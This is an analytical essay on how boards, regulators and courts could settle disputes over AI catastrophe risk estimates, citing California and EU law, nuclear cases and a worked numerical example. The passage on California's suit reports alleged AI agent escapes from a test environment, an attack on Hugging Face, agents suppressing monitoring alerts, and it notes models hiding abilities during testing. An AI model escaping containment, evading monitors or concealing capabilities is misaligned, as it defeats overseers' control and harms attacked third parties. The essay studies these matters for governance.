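Making the case in words instead of numbers doesn't avoid model error either. A developer who argues that its AI model can't cause a catastrophe is in effect setting P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound, at zero. If the argument has a 5% chance of being wrong, and the risk of catastrophe is 1% when it is, the total risk is still 1 in 2,000.

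Gasiola and colleagues suggest a way to limit the number of probability estimates. They read the EU's AI Act as putting severity first, so a regulator would judge how bad a harm could be and estimate its probability only if the harm is severe enough. This saves effort on minor harms, but the probabilities of the most severe harms are the hardest to estimate.

Words seem better for describing how well the evidence supports each claim, and numbers for showing what would change the decision. Board members who can't agree whether an argument has a 1% or a 20% chance of failing may still agree that the argument depends on whether the model was hiding its abilities during testing. They can ask the developer for evidence on that point before they vote.

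## Settling disputes over AI risk estimates

Suppose a developer estimates the yearly risk of a catastrophe from its new model at 1 in 100,000, an outside reviewer estimates it at 1 in 500, and the developer's own limit is 1 in 10,000. The release is acceptable only on the developer's estimate. No law in California or the European Union settles which estimate counts, so the outcome depends on who decides and what they can make the developer hand over.

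### Who decides and what they can demand

A company's board can see all its internal information and can stop a release. OpenAI's restructuring agreement with California's attorney general requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a POLITICO story. But directors rely on what managers show them and answer to investors who may want the release. Shareholders have some leverage over directors in Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate. In 2021 its Court of Chancery let Boeing shareholders sue the company's directors, partly because the board had no regular process for monitoring aircraft safety before the 737 MAX crashes.

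Outside reviewers have no legal power to demand anything. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which provides for independent organisations to verify the safety of AI systems. But Senator McNerney's office, which sponsored the bill, describes the framework as voluntary, and the law does not take effect until January 1, 2027.

California's main rules are in *SB 53*, in force since January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risk and report their assessments when they release a new model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. It doesn't specify how probable the incident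 must be, so a developer that tolerates a 1 in 100 chance and one that tolerates 1 in a million could both comply.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report whose writers include Marta Ziosi, describes the idea behind California's SB 53, which is that companies assess the risks and disclose their evidence, and the government checks their claims. New York and Illinois have similar frameworks. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that transparency alone is not enough. A California Legislature analysis lists late changes that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made the assessments of internal models confidential. Outside critics therefore can't see the estimates for models that a company runs only in its own research environment. The agents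 that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were running in such an environment.

SB 53 also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. That ban is probably the easiest way for an estimate to reach a judge under the law. A developer that published 1 in 100,000 while its own staff believed 1 in 500 would risk liability, but the exception would protect an honest and reasonable estimate even if it was wrong.

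California may soon require more. In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommended state safety standards, mandatory independent testing and a power to order an emergency shutdown. These recommendations are not law, but Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

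The European Union's AI Act gives its regulator, the European Commission, stronger powers. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that European disclosures go directly to regulators, whereas California's transparency reports are public. The Commission can demand documents, appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and request access to the model, including its source code. If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's power to fine these developers began in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

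The EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, but Gasiola and colleagues found no method for calculating it in the Act's impact assessment or the European Commission's later guidelines. For high-risk systems, a separate category that includes software that helps judges interpret the law, the provider may itself conclude that its system poses no significant risk.

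### How courts have handled improbable disasters

Judges have reviewed disputed probabilities of disaster before, mostly by examining how an agency reached its conclusion rather than whether the number was right. When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed the Limerick nuclear plant near Philadelphia, it refused to consider design changes that might limit the damage from a severe accident, relying on a general policy statement about nuclear plant safety.

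In *Limerick Ecology Action v. NRC* (1989), a federal appeals court held that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had breached the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of what they approve. The commission had relied on a general policy statement instead of considering design changes that might reduce the harm from a severe accident at the Limerick nuclear plant. An agency may ignore remote and speculative risks, but the commission had made no reasoned finding that these risks were. The value of design changes also depends on a plant's design and location, so a general statement couldn't cover Limerick.

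The challengers lost on sabotage. The commission maintained that nobody could usefully quantify that risk, and the court accepted this because the challengers had not offered a method. The analysis therefore in effect set the risk of sabotage at zero.

In *New York v. NRC* (2012), a federal appeals court in Washington rejected the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's finding that spent fuel could stay safely at reactor sites for 60 years after a plant's licence expired. The commission had assessed the risk of leaks from storage pools by looking at past leaks, without properly examining what might happen over the next 60 years. It had also considered how unlikely pool fires were, but not how much harm one would do. If, for example, each of 100 pools had a 1 in a million chance of a fire each year, the chance of at least one fire in 60 years would be about 0.6%, and whether that is acceptable depends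 on the damage a fire would cause.

The commission suspended final licensing decisions for about two years while it wrote a longer study and a new rule, which the same court upheld in 2016. A judge can make a decision-maker reconsider, but the decision-maker may reach the same conclusion.

These cases apply only partly to AI because they enforce a duty that binds federal agencies, not companies. Courts have also become less demanding. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court told judges to give agencies substantial deference when reviewing their environmental studies.

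Opponents of the Large Hadron Collider never got a court to examine the probability of a catastrophe. In 2008 Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued in Hawaii to stop American participation in the collider, which they feared might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. The judge dismissed the case, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010, holding that a speculative fear is not an injury that entitles someone to sue and that the US government did not control the collider.

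Germany's Constitutional Court rejected a similar complaint in 2010. It reasoned that a challenger must give a coherent account of how a feared disaster would happen, however large the disaster, because otherwise anyone could stop any experiment by imagining a large enough harm.

The law professor Eric Johnson argued in *The Black Hole Case* (2009) that a court could have examined the risk of the Large Hadron Collider making a dangerous black hole without mastering the physics. It could ask whether the theory might be wrong, whether the scientists had made mistakes, whether their hopes for the experiment made them too ready to accept reassurance, and whether anyone had been careless. The collider's history offered some evidence on these questions. Physicists had once thought that such machines were far too weak to make black holes. After new theories suggested that this one might make them,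 physicists mainly argued that the black holes would evaporate at once. By 2008 they had added an argument based on the survival of dense stars.

A court could treat these revisions as a reason to doubt the next reassurance, although the later arguments were stronger because they relied on less speculative physics. Johnson's questions may suit AI even better, because a developer's staff often have a financial stake in the release.

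### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He claims that OpenAI broke the state's unfair competition law and created a public nuisance. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* pleads the facts "based on information and belief", which means the state has yet to prove them.

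OpenAI disclosed the break-in itself in July, as Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports. Other parts of the story depend on the state's account:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| An agent escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face | Disclosed by OpenAI |
| Hundreds of agents took part | Alleged; the evaluator METR found in August that about 700 had joined |
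| OpenAI missed signs of escape in the preceding weeks | Alleged |
| OpenAI has lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing | Alleged; the state attributes the figure to OpenAI |
| The attack was "entirely foreseeable" | Alleged, and probably the central dispute |
| OpenAI gave investigators little beyond public material | Alleged; OpenAI says it has engaged constructively |

OpenAI also says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. This could matter to a judge choosing a remedy, but a risk is easier to foresee when every laboratory knows about it.

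If California sues a company over AI risk, a judge will probably decide the case alone. In 2020 the state's Supreme Court ruled that companies have no right to a jury when the state seeks penalties and court orders under the unfair competition law. Judges also decide whether to order a company to end a public nuisance. California has its own tests for expert evidence, so neither federal Rule 702 nor the shelved Rule 707 would apply.

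The state doesn't have to prove a particular probability, but the claim of foreseeable harm makes OpenAI's earlier estimates relevant. A judge will want to know how likely the staff thought an escape was before July, and whether anyone had asked. The 80 incidents are hard to interpret without the number of tests. If OpenAI had run 8 million tests in a year, an estimate of 1 in 100,000 per test would have been exactly right, and the company should still have expected more than one escape a week.

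Bonta wants a court order changing OpenAI's practices, repayment of money that others lost, and penalties of $2,500 per violation (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The order would matter much more than the penalties unless the judge counts very many violations.

Juries are more likely to encounter AI risk estimates in private suits for negligence. One traditional test compares the cost of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. For a loss of $1 billion, a risk of 1 in 500 justifies spending up to $2 million on prevention, while a risk of 1 in 100,000 justifies only $10,000.

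### An order for the dispute

A board, regulator or judge can borrow a procedure from the research on jurors, judges and forensic laboratories. Nobody has tested all its steps together, and some of the findings apply to AI risk estimates better than others do.

1. Fix the event and the threshold before anyone estimates. The definition should cover the harm, the period and the expected amount of use. Ordinary risk management also sets its criteria for acceptable risk before the analysis, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, explain. The closest evidence is Scurich and John's experiment on civil commitment, where the wording of a risk changed people's decisions. The same could well happen to a board near its threshold. Nobody has shown that setting the threshold first removes the effect.

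2. Have reviewers estimate before they see the developer's figure. The forensic psychologists who tended to favour the side they thought had hired them showed a problem of loyalty, which hiding a number does not cure. Someone other than the developer should therefore choose the reviewers. The evidence on seeing a number first is mixed, since people in one laboratory study rarely changed their predictions after seeing an algorithm's advice. The step costs almost nothing, though, and the outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case recommended it.

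3. Give the challenger the means to test the estimate. That includes the assumptions, the raw test results and access to the model. In the mock robbery trial, an expert who criticised the particular fingerprint removed far more of its effect than one who criticised fingerprinting in general, and a challenger can't find particular faults without access. The discovery of the hidden function in New York's DNA software supports this too. Both findings carry over well, because AI safety cases also contain choices that outsiders can't see.

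4. State each side's past accuracy beside its number. Mock jurors gave a huge likelihood ratio much less weight once they knew that fingerprint examiners were often wrong. This carries over poorly, because nobody has a record of predicting AI catastrophes. A developer can still report how well it predicted commoner events, such as escapes from test environments or successful attempts to bypass its safeguards. The reviewer should do the same.

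5. Rerun the rival models on shared inputs. When researchers gave two DNA programs more similar data, some of their conflicting results moved closer together. That finding concerns software and not lay people, but lay people need the help, since contradictory experts left mock jurors roughly where they had started. Two models of AI risk may have few inputs in common. Swapping those they share, one at a time, still shows which assumption matters.

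6. Require written reasons for any override. Most judges in the mid-Atlantic bail study did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and Kentucky's judges could depart from a recommendation by saying a few words. Neither study tested written reasons, so the evidence that they improve decisions is indirect. The nuclear cases give better support, because the courts found the gaps by reading the commission's reasons.

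7. Record the forecast, the decision and what happened, including near misses. Researchers could learn how bail judges performed only because courts kept such records. This carries over well for common events. It can't confirm a figure of 1 in 100,000 for a catastrophe, but a run of unexpected escapes would be evidence against one.

### Applying it to 1 in 500 and 1 in 100,000

Suppose the two sides behind the figures at the start agree that the event is a cyberattack, carried out with the model's help, that causes more than $1 billion in damage within a year of release. Each side multiplies three probabilities, invented here for illustration: that the model has a dangerous ability the developer's tests missed, that someone tries to use it for such an attack, and that the safeguards fail. Both put the second at 10%. The developer puts the first and third at 1% each, and the reviewer puts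 them at 25% and 8%.

| Hidden ability | Safeguards fail | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's 1% | Developer's 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Developer's 1% | Reviewer's 8% | 1 in 12,500 |
| Reviewer's 25% | Developer's 1% | 1 in 4,000 |
| Reviewer's 25% | Reviewer's 8% | 1 in 500 |

With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, the model passes if the developer is right about the hidden ability and fails if the reviewer is right, whichever of them is right about the safeguards.

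The board should first pay outside testers to try to draw out the ability. Suppose they would find it 90% of the time if the model had it, and never if the model did not. Finding nothing would then be 10 times more probable if the model lacked the ability, so that result would cut the reviewer's odds that the ability exists from 1:3 to 1:30, or about 3%. That would make the total risk about 1 in 31,000 with the developer's figure for safeguards and 1 in 3,900 with the reviewer's, so the board would still need to settle the safeguards figure.

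Suppose the testers then try 400 times to bypass the safeguards and succeed 8 times, a rate of 2%. The yearly risk comes to about 1 in 15,500, which is under the threshold. The margin is thin, because a true bypass rate of nearly 4% could also produce this result and would put the risk at about 1 in 8,000. The total also leaves out errors in the risk model itself, such as a route to disaster that both sides missed. A cautious board could fix the bypasses and test again, or release the AI only to vetted users. If it releases the AI to everyone, it has to write down why.

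A board that averaged the two original figures, weighting each by its chance of being right, would have refused the release. Even with a 5% chance that the reviewer was right, the combined risk is 0.05 × 0.002 + 0.95 × 0.00001, or about 1 in 9,100. But the same rule would reward exaggeration. A reviewer who claimed a risk of 1 in 2 would need only about a 1 in 5,600 chance of being right to block the release. The German court worried about a similar problem. Requiring the challenger to name a mechanism and test it makes exaggeration less effective.

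### Delay, false precision, gaming and deference

The most obvious drawback is delay. The suspension of nuclear licensing lasted about two years, longer than many AI models stay current, and a slow review can also hold back a model's benefits. But AI reviews can be much shorter. The DeepMind review took three months of part-time work, and a developer could start a review before it finishes training the model. A deadline would also help, as long as missing it doesn't automatically allow the release. Otherwise, a developer could get its model released by answering slowly.

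A risk of 1 in 15,500 also looks far more exact than three partly guessed probabilities can justify. The board should treat it as a rough guide to which disagreement matters and check how much it changes when the inputs do. But a risk that nobody quantifies can drop out of the analysis, as the sabotage ruling in *Limerick* shows.

Gaming is harder to prevent, because a developer can define the event narrowly or repeat a test until it passes. The event should therefore be defined before testing, and the record should include every run. Recording failures also gives companies a reason not to look for them. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own report that its agents could suppress monitoring alerts, and another company might decide that it is safer not to investigate. Confidential reporting to a regulator reduces that incentive but keeps the evidence from outside critics. A reasonable compromise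 is to publish the number of incidents and tests and give the details only to the regulator.

The developer will usually have the larger model, more staff and all the data, and a lay adjudicator may mistake the bigger calculation for the better one. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the Supreme Court held that judges must generally be at their "most deferential" when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. But a company estimating the risk of its own product is not entitled to the same deference, because it is not a public agency.

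The experiments and bail studies found little automatic deference to software. The bigger danger is that nobody presents the other side, since mock jurors convicted far more often when no defence expert answered the prosecution's expert. Under California's current rules, a developer can refuse its critics access and then point out that they have no figures of their own.
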